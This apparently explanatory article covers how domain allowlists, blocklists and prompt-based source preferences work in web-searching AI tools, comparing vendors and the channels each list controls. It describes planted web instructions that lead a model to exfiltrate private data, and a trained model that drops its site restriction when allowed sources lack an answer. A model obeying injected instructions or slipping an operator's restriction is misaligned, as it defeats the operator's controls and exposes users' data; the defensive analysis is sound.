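# Domain allowlists and source restrictions on web-searching language models

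## How language models search the web, and why operators restrict their sources

A domain allowlist is a list of the only websites that a piece of software may use. A blocklist instead excludes the sites on it and permits all others. Companies that sell language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now offer both kinds of list to customers whose applications search the web. Anthropic, which makes Claude, included both when it opened web search to outside developers in May 2025.

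A language model can answer many questions from what it learned in training, but that knowledge stops at a certain date and is patchy on obscure subjects, so web search fills the gaps. Two parties share control over what the model reads. The provider runs the model or the search service. The operator is the business or developer that builds an application on top, such as a hospital's question-answering assistant, and writes a list of domains to control which sites the model can use. Software called a domain filter compares each web address with the list and admits or rejects it. Operators can also limit sources through written instructions to the model or a hand-picked collection of documents. The term "source restriction" covers all of these methods.

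Operators who write a list usually want to control where the content of answers comes from. A domain filter controls only which web addresses pass, so how well it achieves that goal depends on how the search runs.

### From question to cited answer

Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, shows an example of a short search. Someone asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, and the model writes the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's software runs the query and returns the address and title of a Wikipedia article, along with text from it. The model then gives the date with a citation containing the address, the title and up to 150 characters of the passage.

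Harder questions take more turns. Suppose a nurse asks a medical AI assistant how doctors use semaglutide, a diabetes drug, and whether official advice on it has changed this year. In the search step, the model writes a query and a search engine returns about ten addresses with extracts. In the fetch step, the model selects a promising result and the software retrieves the whole page from its address. The page links to a newer notice, which the model also fetches. The notice contains a technical term that the nurse did not use, so the model searches again with that term. When it has enough information, it writes an answer with citations. *Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on retrieval for such systems, describes the same cycle in general form: the model reasons about what is missing, writes a query, and adds the retrieved passages to its working text, repeating this until it judges the material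 sufficient.

In these hosted tools, the model writes web requests and the provider's software carries them out. A filter can therefore reject an address even if the model requests it.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the loop in 171,264 real conversations that 613 users of four chatbots donated. The averages below cover prompts that led to a search.

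| Chatbot | Queries per prompt | Addresses returned per prompt | Share of returned addresses that the answer cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.80 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.55 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 14 | 34.1% |

Later queries in a conversation drew more of their new words from earlier results. An unwanted page in the early results may therefore influence later searches as well as the answer.

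Models don't search the web for every prompt, and a domain list has no effect when they don't. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models through their APIs, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

### Addresses and indexes

Lists act on parts of a web address. In `support.example.org/guides/refunds`, the host is `support.example.org`, the name of the site that receives the request. It reads from right to left: `org` is the top-level domain, `example.org` is the name that somebody registered, and `support.example.org` is a subdomain of it. The path, `/guides/refunds`, identifies one page on the host. Mozilla's *What is a URL?* compares the domain name to the town in a postal address and the path to the building. Most list entries are domain names. Some tools also accept a path, and matching rules differ between vendors.

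A domain and its subdomains do not always have the same owner. Whoever registers `example.org` also controls its subdomains. But web.dev, a reference site for web developers, gives `github.io` as an example of a "public suffix", a name under which other people can register their own names. Sites such as `example.github.io` may be unrelated to the others under `github.io`, and an operator who adds `github.io` to an allowlist admits all of them.

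The search step is also limited to what is in the search engine's index, a database built before the query arrives. According to Google, its automated programs download pages they have discovered, its software analyses the pages and stores the information in the index, and its engine looks for matches there at query time. Google does not promise to index any given page. It also groups pages with similar content and selects one to represent the group. A notice on an approved health agency's site may therefore be missing from the results even though the site is on the allowlist. The fetch step might still reach it through a link.

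Providers' search engines also select sources before any operator's list applies. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but Amani and colleagues found neither site in Claude's. The same allowlist may therefore yield rather different sources with different providers.

### Cited sources and consulted sources

A cited source is one that the answer displays to the reader. A consulted source is one whose text reached the model, whether or not the answer mentions it. OpenAI reports the two separately to developers. Citations appear in the answer, and a field named `sources` lists every address the model consulted. OpenAI notes that this field often lists more sources than the answer cites.

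The last column of the table above shows how much longer it can be. In Grok's case, more than 98% of the returned addresses never appeared in the answer. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used language models to check each claim against the retrieved pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by a search result that the answer did not cite, but not by any page that it did cite. The model did not necessarily take those claims from the uncited pages, since the facts might have been in its training data. Still, an operator who checks only the cited pages is checking a small and unrepresentative part of the material the model received.

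The fuller record may have gaps too. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. The logs of OpenAI's GPT-4o models matched their citations almost perfectly, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI was withholding pages the models had read but not cited. They also found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from the log. Those models are now old, and OpenAI has since documented its `sources` field as complete, but operators still have to trust the provider that it is.

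### Retrieval from a fixed corpus

An older arrangement avoids much of this by searching only a fixed corpus, a stored collection of documents that does not change during use. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) credits Lewis and colleagues (2020) with its standard form, a language model coupled to an external index. In the simple version, as *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) describes it, software finds the documents most similar to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in view. The operator chose every document beforehand, so somebody can read or replace the whole collection before anyone uses the system. With a domain list, the operator chooses the websites, but other people control what they contain and can change it later. Microsoft's *Transparency Note*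 for its healthcare agent service describes a product that can either search the customer's own documents or run a Bing search over websites the customer has selected. A patient might not notice which one is in use, but only the stored documents give the operator a knowledge boundary (a stated limit on what can inform an answer) that somebody can inspect in full.

### What operators want from a restriction

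Anthropic gave two reasons for domain lists in its 2025 announcement. Allowlists limit results to approved sources, and blocklists keep out "sensitive, competitive, or inappropriate content". In practice, operators have at least four purposes, and a filter that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

A filter that rarely lets through an excluded page can still fail often when the model receives many pages for each answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in every hundred addresses reaching the model is off the list, and that failures are independent. At ChatGPT's average of 43 addresses per prompt, the chance that the model reads at least one excluded page for an answer is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35%. With the same filter, the chance is 13% at DeepSeek's average of 14 addresses.

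The most familiar reason to restrict sources is quality, and medicine is the standard example. OpenAI's sample code for developers includes a question about semaglutide and limits the search to five sites: PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), a registry of clinical trials, the World Health Organization, and two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration. Such a list considerably changes which sources an assistant can use. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) sorted 615 sources that ChatGPT had cited in answers about health. Government resources made up 19.3%, medical institutions 30.6%, commercial health sites 12.4% and encyclopedias 10.7%. An assistant limited to government agencies could not use about four fifths of these sources.

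Yet an imperfect filter can still serve this purpose. If a teaching hospital's page gets past an agencies-only list, the list has failed, but the patient probably has not been harmed, because the harm comes from wrong content and most of the excluded pages are not wrong. An older result is consistent with this. *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models* tested GPT-4 on infection control questions. It scored 98.9% without what the paper calls CDC restrictions and 97.9% with them, a difference well inside the margin of error. Some products also plan for exceptions. Microsoft's *Safe web search in Dragon Copilot* describes an assistant for clinicians that offers a wider web search when its curated sources cannot answer.

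Legal and licensing limits are stricter. In June 2025 the BBC threatened legal action against Perplexity, whose product answers questions from live web pages, for using BBC content in its searches. Strauss and colleagues cite the dispute as one of several over unpaid use. An operator with no licence for a publisher's articles might put that publisher on a blocklist. Retrieving even one of the publisher's pages is then a failure, even if the answer is correct and never cites it, because the complaint is about use. With the imperfect filter, an assistant that handles 1,000 questions a day at ChatGPT's average would retrieve about 430 excluded addresses daily. How many of those would be excused under a contract or in court depends on the terms. An operator could probably survive a few accidental retrievals if it stopped them promptly, but a steady daily count is harder to explain. The publisher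 may also be counting the visits. Willison (2025) observed in *Claude API* that the fetch tool in Anthropic's consumer app identifies itself to the sites it visits.

Security gives operators the least choice about restricting sources. Anyone who writes a web page can plant instructions in it for models that read it. If a model also has private material in view, such as a company's customer records, it may obey and send some of that material to an outside server. In the guide to its fetch tool (the edition for Claude 4.6), Anthropic warns of this risk wherever Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data, and suggests switching the tool off, capping the number of fetches, or allowing only domains known to be safe. The tool also refuses any address the model has made up. Willison considers the allowlist a much stronger protection, provided that none of the listed domains can be used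 to send data out, which he calls "a tricky proposition" to ensure. Untrusted pages can also endanger the machine the browser runs on. Playwright is software that lets a program operate a web browser, and its *Networking and Security* tells users never to browse untrusted pages with it, because web content can escape the browser and run code on the machine.

One failure can be enough here, and the data can't be recovered. The arithmetic above also understates the risk, because it assumed that failures occur at random. An attacker tries to be the one address in a hundred where a failure occurs, so a low average rate on ordinary pages is little reassurance. A list of permitted results also doesn't stop the query itself from leaving the organization. Microsoft handles that separately in Dragon Copilot's web search by sending only a short keyword query and never the full patient record.

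Operators also restrict sources when they test models. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 1,000 research questions and access to the web, and someone has posted the questions with their answers on a public site. A model that retrieves the posted answers earns points for copying, so the evaluator blocks the site. Evaluators can work out fairly precisely how much failure of the block they can tolerate. If the model would get 50% right without the posted answers, and it finds the posted answer to 2% of the questions, its score rises to 0.98 × 50 + 2 = 51%. This one-point error hardly matters when the evaluator wants to know whether the model is any good, but it matters a great deal when two models are a point apart and only one of them found the answers. Unlike a data leak, the damage can be repaired afterwards if the provider's log shows every page the model consulted, because the evaluator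 can check the retrieved addresses and discard the affected questions.

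## What allowlists, blocklists and source preferences mean in current tools

An evaluator who blocks the site with the posted answers has dealt with one copy of them. If somebody reposts the questions on a new site a week later, the blocklist lets that site through because nobody has added it. An allowlist would reject the new site, also because nobody has added it. This is the main difference between the two: a blocklist admits a domain that nobody thought of, and an allowlist rejects it. (The same goes for egress allowlists, which limit the hosts that software may contact over a network.)

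A blocklist usually fails by letting in pages from bad sites its writer didn't foresee, while an allowlist usually fails by excluding useful pages from sites its writer didn't think to include. For example, a hospital that lists five health agencies may have left out the one that issued this month's warning. People may not notice the omission. Anthropic treats a search with no matching results as a success and returns an empty list, so an application that checks only for error messages won't detect the problem.

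A mistake in a single entry also has opposite effects on allowlists and blocklists. If an operator types `redit.com` for `reddit.com`, an allowlist excludes Reddit and a blocklist lets it through. An overly broad entry such as `github.io` admits unrelated sites on an allowlist and blocks them on a blocklist. A matching rule under which `example.com` also covers `docs.example.com` makes an allowlist more permissive and a blocklist less permissive, so it doesn't help much to call a vendor's rule strict or loose.

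Which error matters more depends on the operator's purpose. A blocklist can exclude an unlicensed publisher, at least on the publisher's own site, because the operator knows the name. An operator worried about planted instructions needs an allowlist, because an attacker can register a new domain at any time and the operator can't block it in advance.

### How the rules differ between vendors

Most vendors offer both allowlists and blocklists, but a list copied from one tool to another may not produce the same result. The most obvious difference is the size limit. xAI's *Web Search*, the documentation for Grok's search tool, gives a limit of five domains for either list. That is just enough for OpenAI's sample allowlist for questions about semaglutide, but a blocklist of five can do little more than keep out a few known sites. Perplexity's search filter takes up to 20 entries, according to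 TanStack, which includes Perplexity's search in one of its open-source libraries for developers. Amazon raised the limit to 100 domains per list in AgentCore, its service for running AI agents, according to AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026).

Exa and Tavily sell web search to developers who supply their own model. Sample code in Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* sends Exa an include list and an exclude list in the same request. Tavily's *Controlling Search Results with Include and Exclude Domains* describes an include list that limits results to the listed domains, and Tavily advises developers to keep include and exclude lists short.

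The rules can also differ within one company. By default, Google's Search tool has a list of up to 2,000 excluded domains but no allowlist, and the exclusions don't work in the Gemini API, the more widely used route to Google's models. Google Cloud's *Grounding API* includes the exclusion list in its sample code and lists a data store of the customer's own documents as a separate option. In *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*, Tian_Zhh asked on Google's developer forum how to confine Gemini's searches to chosen domains, and the reply recommended a separate product, Vertex AI Search. Yet Google Cloud's *Google Search tool*, the documentation for its agent-building product, describes a field that restricts results to as many as 20 domains.

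OpenAI's support for domain lists also depends on the interface. OpenAI supports domain filters only in its Responses API with the current search tool, not in its older preview tool or its Chat Completions search models. OpenAI's *Web search*, which covers the newer Agents API, lists a setting for allowlists but none for blocklists. An operator who moves an application between these interfaces should check that the domain list still applies.

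In the table, a dash means that the sources named here don't settle the point.

| Tool | Maximum entries (allow / block) | Both lists in one request? | Does a domain cover its subdomains? | Paths and wildcards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | 100 / 100 | Text has "or", sample code sends both | Yes | – |
| Anthropic | No fixed number; very long lists cause an error | No | Yes | Paths for search only; `*` only within the path |
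| Perplexity, per TanStack | 20 in a single list | No | – | Paths and top-level domains |
| Google, Search tool | No allowlist / 2,000 | No allowlist | – | – |
| Google Cloud, agent-building product | 20 / 2,000 | Yes, and exclusions win | – | Separate field for single pages |
| xAI | 5 / 5 | No | – | – |
| Exa, per Google Cloud | – | Sample code sends both | With `*.` in front | Paths; `*.` for subdomains |
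| Tavily | – | Yes | – | – |
| AWS, AgentCore | 100 / 100 | Yes | – | – |

OpenAI's entry under "both lists" reflects an ambiguity in its guide. The text offers up to 100 allowed domains "or" up to 100 blocked ones, which suggests a choice, but the sample code sends the five medical sites as an allowlist and Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia as a blocklist in the same request. The guide from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, has the same "or" and a very similar sample. The blocklist in these samples has no effect because the allowlist already excludes all three sites.

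Using both lists is useful when the blocklist removes part of what the allowlist admits. An operator might allow `nih.gov`, the domain of the US National Institutes of Health, and block one subdomain that hosts personal blogs. The tool then needs a rule for pages that match both lists. Google Cloud's agent-building product always excludes them. Linkup, another search vendor, promises that when both lists are set, results include only addresses that match the allowlist, but this doesn't cover what happens to an address that matches both. Anthropic returns an error for any request with both lists, so its customers have to list the subdomains they want one by one.

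Perplexity takes allowed and blocked domains in the same field and uses a hyphen to mark the blocked ones, so `-pinterest.com` blocks Pinterest. If the operator forgets the hyphen, the entry restricts the search to Pinterest instead.

### Five addresses and two entries

Suppose an operator allowlists `nih.gov` and `example.com/blog`, and the model comes across five addresses. One is a page on `nih.gov` itself, and another is on PubMed, whose host is `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`. The other three are on `example.com`: a post in the blog, a page called `/blog-archive`, and the price list. Anthropic's *Server tools* has different rules for search and fetch, so it gets two rows. A dash again means the rules above don't settle the case.

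| Tool | `nih.gov/health` | `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov/123` | `example.com/blog/post-1` | `example.com/blog-archive` | `example.com/pricing` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Admits | Admits | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, search | Admits | Admits | Admits | – | Rejects |
| Anthropic, fetch | Admits | Admits | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Perplexity | Admits | – | Admits | – | Rejects |
| Exa | Admits | – | Admits | – | Rejects |
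| Google Cloud (agent-building product), xAI, Tavily, AgentCore | Admits | – | – | – | – |

Google's plain Search tool is left out because it has no allowlist. Dashes mark cases that an operator can check by sending a test request, which is worth doing before relying on any list.

The PubMed column matters most in practice, because large institutions spread their material over many subdomains. OpenAI and Anthropic automatically include subdomains when a domain is listed. Exa's *Domain Path Filter Support* (2025) gives the entry `*.substack.com` as a match for any subdomain of the newsletter site Substack, which suggests that a plain `nih.gov` might not cover PubMed. But in another of Exa's examples, `linkedin.com/company` matches an address on `www.linkedin.com`, so a plain entry covers at least the `www` subdomain. The cautious choice with Exa is to list both `nih.gov` and `*.nih.gov`. Anthropic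 would return an error for the same pair, because it rejects any wildcard in the domain itself. Developers using a software kit from Glitch9 for xAI are instructed to give excluded domains without subdomains, so an operator may not be able to block one part of a site and keep the rest.

An entry that names a subdomain can cover less than its writer intends. Under Anthropic's rules, `docs.example.com` covers only that subdomain, not `example.com` or `api.example.com`. OpenAI's sample list includes `www.cdc.gov`, which in Anthropic's tool would admit the CDC's main site but not its data portal at `data.cdc.gov`. Microsoft's sample blocks `en.wikipedia.org`, which under the same rule would leave Wikipedia's other language editions available.

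The `/blog-archive` column depends on how the software compares paths. A character-by-character comparison finds `example.com/blog` at the start of `example.com/blog-archive` and admits the page, while a comparison of whole segments, the parts between slashes, treats `blog` and `blog-archive` as different and rejects it. Anthropic's rule is that a path entry matches "anything after the path", and its example, a page one level down, fits either method. Parallel, another search vendor, specifies that matching is by segment and case-sensitive, so `/blog` covers neither `/blog-archive` nor `/Blog/post-1`. Parallel also accepts endings such as `.gov` as entries, which would solve the hospital's problem of the forgotten agency but would also admit every other US government site.

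The difference between Anthropic's two rows comes from a rule in the November 2026 edition of its documentation. The fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry that contains a path never matches. A fetch allowlist containing only `example.com/blog` therefore blocks every page. The model can find a blog post in its search results and read the extract, but it can't open the post. An operator would probably notice this quickly, because the application stops working.

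A blocklist with a path entry fails less visibly. An operator who trusts the articles on `example.com` but not its discussion forum might block `example.com/forum` in both the search and fetch tools. Forum pages disappear from the search results, but the entry has no effect in the fetch tool, so the model can still open a forum thread that an article links to. An older edition of Anthropic's page on the fetch tool described the rule differently, and operators who wrote their lists from it should check them. Operators can replace the path entry with the bare domain, but then a blocklist also blocks the reliable articles, and an allowlist admits the whole site.

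### When an organisation and a request both have lists

Large customers often want two layers of control. An administrator sets a list for the whole organisation, and each application adds a narrower one for its own requests. The usual way to combine them is to admit a page only if every layer would admit it. Let A₁ be the set of pages that the organisation's allowlist admits and A₂ the set that the request's allowlist admits, with the whole web standing in for a missing allowlist. Let B₁ and B₂ be the pages on the two blocklists. The permitted pages are then

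(A₁ ∩ A₂) − (B₁ ∪ B₂)

which means the pages on both allowlists, minus the pages on either blocklist. If the organisation allows `nih.gov`, `who.int` and `cdc.gov`, and a request allows `cdc.gov` and `example.com`, the model can use only `cdc.gov`. If the organisation also blocks Reddit and the request blocks Quora, both stay out.

AWS announced that an agent using Amazon's AgentCore can send include and exclude lists with each search, and that administrators can set an allowlist at the gateway, the point through which the agent's requests pass. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore*, a repost of AWS's technical article, calls this a layered model. Fernandes's *An agent can narrow its own web search, but never widen it* quotes AWS's documentation on how the lists combine: "Runtime filters can narrow but never expand the scope set by an administrator."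 Fernandes, who says he has not tested the service, explains that this rule matters for AgentCore in particular because the agent itself can fill in the lists for a search. If the software added the agent's include list to the administrator's allowlist, the agent could reach an unapproved site by listing it.

According to the September 2025 edition of its guide, Anthropic also let a request narrow the organisation's list but not extend it, but a request that conflicted with the organisation's settings failed with an error. The request for `cdc.gov` and `example.com` in the example above would have failed, whereas AgentCore would run it on `cdc.gov` alone. With an error, the developer learns straight away that the lists conflict. However, an administrator who removes a domain from the organisation's list can break every application whose requests still include it.

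Software that combines lists like this can make two mistakes. The first is to compare only the text of the entries and not the pages they cover. If an organisation allows `nih.gov` and a request allows `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`, the lists have no entry in common, but both allow all of PubMed. Software that looked only for identical entries would leave the model with nothing to read. The second mistake can occur when two allowlists cover none of the same pages, so no page should be permitted. In many programs an empty list means that no filter is set, and a program that confused the two cases would open the whole web. None of the vendors above is known to make this second mistake, but an operator can check for it with a single request.

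Intermediary software can also drop a domain list before it reaches the search tool. Many developers use such software to give several vendors' tools a common format. One such program, LiteLLM, has a standard field for a domain filter, but in early August 2026 its documentation for AgentCore marked that field "ignored (no equivalent)". This was accurate, because AWS did not announce AgentCore's filters until August 19. But a developer who set the field would have got unfiltered results even though the request appeared to contain a filter.

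### Enforced filters and preferences

Software enforces the filters described so far, whatever the model writes. Operators also have weaker methods, better described as preferences, which work only as long as the model follows them.

The most common source preference is an instruction in the prompt, which Fernandes calls "a request, not a rule". For example, OpenAI's guide to its Agents API includes a request to search NASA's website for the reason Mars looks red. The search tool in this request has no allowlist, so it would have returned pages from other sites if the agent had searched more widely. In a test run on September 10, 2026, the agent searched NASA's site and cited its page of facts about Mars. An operator can't tell from one successful run how often the agent will stay on the site, especially in a long task in which it reads many pages after the instruction.

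The `site:` operator is harder to classify because the search engine applies it but the model writes it. Many search engines accept it as part of a query, so `site:nih.gov semaglutide` asks for pages about semaglutide on `nih.gov` only. It can work as well as a filter for that query, but the model can leave it out of the next one or choose a different site. The lists that an AgentCore agent sends with its own searches have the same weakness unless the developer's code fills them in. The software enforces these lists for that search, but the agent chooses what they contain. The administrator's list is the only one the agent cannot change.

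Exa's *search api guide for coding agents* recommends a filter when a result outside it "would be unusable to you" and suggests putting softer preferences in the text of the query. By this test, an operator with a licensing problem or private data to protect needs a filter. An operator who only thinks that official sources are usually better may do well with a preference, because the model can then look elsewhere when those sources have no answer. Exa also tells developers to put a path in the filter and not to repeat it in the query as a `site:` operator.

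A setting's name doesn't reliably show whether it restricts results to the listed domains or only prioritises them. Google Cloud's agent-building product has a field called "Preferred domains", but Google describes it as a list to which the tool restricts its results. The tool also fetches any pages that the operator separately supplies as context, even when their domains aren't preferred, unless an exclusion blocks them. The operator can also put further addresses in the agent's instructions for it to fetch while it runs. Linkup is clearer because it has separate options for including and prioritising domains. Tavily's 2025 help page describes its include list as a strict restriction, but Tavily has since introduced `include_domains_mode`. The name suggests that an include list can now work in more than one way, so operators should check which mode they are using.

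### Training a model to restrict its own searches

If instructions are unreliable, a developer might try training a model to restrict its searches. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, did this with a system called WebFilter, though they aimed to keep misinformation out of answers, not to enforce an operator's list. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and gave it a prompt that explained search operators and told it to favour trusted sites such as Wikipedia. The prompt did little by itself. Without a reward for using operators, the model included them in fewer than 10% of its queries.

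The researchers then used reinforcement learning. For each training question the model made 16 attempts, each with up to ten searches. A formula scored every attempt, and training made the better-than-average attempts more likely in future. The score R was

- −1 if the output had the wrong format;
- 0.4z + 0.2c + 0.4F if the format was right and this sum was not zero;
- 0.1 if the sum was zero but at least one query contained a search operator;
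- 0 otherwise.

Here z is 1 if a larger model judges the answer correct, and c is 1 if that model judges that the operators improved the search. F is twice the number of words shared by the model's answer and the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. A perfect answer scores 0.8 if found without operators and 1 if found with helpful ones.

The 0.1 has a large effect early in training, despite its size. The method subtracts the average score of the 16 attempts from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation, so it responds to relative differences. Suppose all 16 attempts at a hard question are completely wrong and four of them used an operator. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the adjusted scores are about +1.7 for those four attempts and −0.6 for the other twelve. The model learns to use operators even though they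 haven't yet helped it answer anything.

With this reward, the model came to use an operator in more than 75% of its queries. The effect on accuracy was smaller. The next table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, accepted as correct for three versions: one with neither the operator reward nor the judge's verdicts, one with only the operator reward, and one with both.

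| Question set | Neither | Operator reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | 82.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| HotpotQA | 59.9 | 60.1 | 65.2 |
| 2Wiki | 58.2 | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| MuSiQue | 26.2 | 27.6 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 65.8 | 65.2 | 74.3 |

Each set had 512 questions except Bamboogle, which had 125, so scores are uncertain by about two percentage points, or four for Bamboogle. The operator reward alone produced a gain clearly larger than this uncertainty only on 2Wiki. Adding the judge's verdicts raised the Bamboogle score by nine points, which is only about 11 questions. The full system also beat DeepResearcher, a competing system that can browse websites, on all six sets, but by at most 1.5 points. These results are some evidence that the training helped the model answer questions, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

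The study is weaker evidence about source restriction than the 75% suggests. The operators that earned the reward included `AND` and the minus sign as well as `site:`. `AND` requires both terms but doesn't restrict sources, and the researchers don't report how many queries named a site. The reward also required an operator in only one query per attempt, so a model could earn it with one restricted search and nine unrestricted ones. The reward formula didn't compare the retrieved addresses with a list. The model itself chose which sites to name, as when it added `site:imdb.com` to a question about film release dates.

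In one of the paper's success stories, the model searched Wikipedia for a product, found nothing useful, and then found the answer by repeating the search without the site restriction. Dai and colleagues present this as a good search strategy, and it is for a system they reward for correct answers. For an operator with a strict allowlist, it would be a failure, because the model learned to drop the restriction when the permitted source had nothing useful, which is when the operator most needs the restriction to hold.

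Better training could fix some of this. A reward could require `site:` in every query and check each result against the operator's list, but it would cover only the queries. If a model searches for `site:nih.gov semaglutide`, opens a result and follows a link to a drug manufacturer's website, the restriction no longer applies, because the request for that page contains an address and no search operator. WebFilter worked from Google's search results and lacked DeepResearcher's browsing tool, so the experiments couldn't measure how often a model with well-restricted queries goes on to open pages on other sites.

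## Which steps of a search a list covers

A domain list can stop a model from following a link to an excluded site only if the software making the request checks the list first. This is an instance of complete mediation, one of eight design principles for secure systems in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle requires a system to check every access to every object for permission, so a single unchecked route violates it.

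Outside text can reach a web-searching model in at least seven ways. The model can read search extracts or fetch pages, and a redirect can replace a fetched page with one on another site. If the agent has a shell, which runs typed commands, it can download a page with a command such as `curl` without using the search or fetch tool. Connected tools, such as a link to a company's ticket system, return text from their own servers. Some providers add live data feeds on subjects such as sport. The text may also come from a copy that the provider stored earlier. Different software often handles each route, so an operator has to find out which routes the list covers.

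### One list in Claude Desktop

Companies can run Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for personal computers, with a model from their own cloud provider. An administrator can then set an egress allowlist with the `coworkEgressAllowedHosts` setting. According to Anthropic, the list works differently in the app's three kinds of session: Chat, Cowork (for longer tasks) and Code (for programming).

In Chat and Cowork, the app on the user's device fetches pages. It checks every address, including the target of any redirect, against the list before sending the request. If the list is empty or missing, the app refuses every fetch. The same list limits commands in the agent's shell, which runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the machine.

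The list doesn't apply to web search. Usually the model's provider runs the search on its own servers, without involving the app. Anthropic also offers a search tool that runs inside the app and sends queries to a vendor such as Brave or Tavily, but the list doesn't apply to that tool either. Suppose a hospital allows only `www.who.int`. The agent searches for semaglutide and receives an extract from a manufacturer's website. It gets an error when it tries to open the page, but the extract is already in the model's conversation.

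When a company connects its own search server, the app accepts up to ten results per search, with an extract of up to 600 characters from each. One search can therefore bring in 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words, from sites that aren't on the list. A company with its own server could remove those results there, but others need a filter from the model provider or the search vendor. The list does limit network traffic as intended, since a search on someone else's servers opens no connection from the user's device to the sites in the results. But it doesn't control which sites the extracts come from, which matters when an administrator relies on it to restrict sources.

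In Code sessions, by contrast, each host on the same list becomes a rule that approves fetches from that host in advance, and nothing blocks fetches from unlisted hosts. Some modes require the user to approve those fetches, but Auto mode, in which new Code sessions start, does not. An administrator who sees Cowork refuse an unlisted page might wrongly assume that Code would refuse it too. To restrict fetches in Code, the administrator has to require approval for every fetch or remove the fetch tool.

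In Code sessions, the list stops shell commands from reaching unlisted hosts when the sandbox is running. The sandbox doesn't run on Windows, so commands there can reach any host that the company's network allows.

A missing list stops every fetch in the Chat and Cowork parts of the app, but restricts nothing in Code's preview pane, which displays web pages under development. An administrator who wants to permit no hosts should therefore enter an explicitly empty list.

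Claude Code, the programming agent behind these sessions, applies domain rules differently across its tools. According to Anthropic's tools reference, a rule allowing fetches from a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed shell commands, but the fetch tool does not use the sandbox's own allowlist. Administrators can only allow or forbid the search tool as a whole. Claude can attach a domain list to a search, but it chooses the domains itself, so the list is only a preference. However, the search tool returns titles and addresses without extracts, so much less text from unlisted sites reaches the model through search.

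### One list for search, fetch and shell

Anthropic's cloud service for running agents is closer to complete mediation. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a "limited" networking mode in which one host list applies to the sandbox, the fetch tool and the search tool, even though the web tools run on Anthropic's servers rather than in the sandbox. A fetch from an unlisted host returns an error, and the search tool omits unlisted hosts from its results. In this mode, the manufacturer's extract would never reach the hospital's agent.

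Because the list also covers shell commands, any host that an operator adds for the search tool becomes open to the shell as well. This is a drawback because a shell command can send data or submit a form, while the search tool can only read. Operators can avoid part of this problem by giving the web tools a second, narrower list, but they can't allow a host for search while blocking it for the shell.

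An operator whose agent needs to install software can switch on access to package managers, the services that distribute programming libraries. This opens 36 more hosts to shell commands but none to the web tools. Some of these hosts, including GitHub and GitLab, are open publishing sites, so the setting also lets in text from a very large number of authors, even if the operator sees it as only a technical convenience. Anthropic maintains this group of hosts and can change it.

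Entries in the host list also match differently from entries in Anthropic's domain filters. In the host list, `who.int` matches only that exact host, whereas in a domain filter it also matches `www.who.int`. An operator who copies a domain list into the host list may lose most of the intended sites.

Other vendors' network lists can cover much less. CassidyAI runs AI agents for businesses, and the network controls in its *code sandbox* documentation apply only to sessions in which an agent runs code or creates files. They don't control web search, web fetch or connected tools. In the table, which compares the four arrangements, "Yes" means that the list limits the channel, and a dash means that the documentation doesn't make this clear.

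| How text arrives | Claude Desktop, Chat and Cowork | Claude Desktop, Code | Anthropic's cloud agents, limited networking | CassidyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fetched pages | Yes | Approves listed hosts but doesn't block others | Yes | No |
| Redirects to another host | Yes | New address goes back to the model | – | No |
| Shell commands | Yes, apart from hosts that a plugin declares for its own tool | Only where the sandbox runs | Yes, apart from package hosts if switched on | Yes |
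| Connected tools | No | No | Only the address of the tool's server | No |
| Files already in the session | No | No | No | – |

No list in the table limits the sources a connected tool can draw on. The cloud service can block an agent from contacting a tool's server, but once it allows contact, the server can return text from anywhere. If a nurse pastes a newspaper article into a support ticket and the agent opens the ticket through a connected tool, the article reaches the model without any request to the newspaper's site. Companies using Claude Desktop can also route its page fetches through their own server. The app's list then has no effect on those fetches, so any restriction has to be on the company's server.

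Switching off a tool has similar limits. Anthropic's *Tools*, which covers the same cloud service, lists the shell, fetch tool and search tool as separate items. All three are on by default, and an operator has to switch each one off separately. An agent without the fetch tool can still read search results, and can download pages with a shell command if the network settings permit the host.

### Three ways to treat a redirect

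A redirect is a server's reply that sends the client to another address. Websites use redirects for ordinary reasons, such as moving a page or shortening a link. They are a problem for a domain filter because the final page may be on a different host from the one the filter checked.

Suppose an operator's allowlist contains only `health.example.org`. A page there links to `health.example.org/go/117`, which redirects to `news.example.com/story`. The fetch tool could handle the link in three ways.

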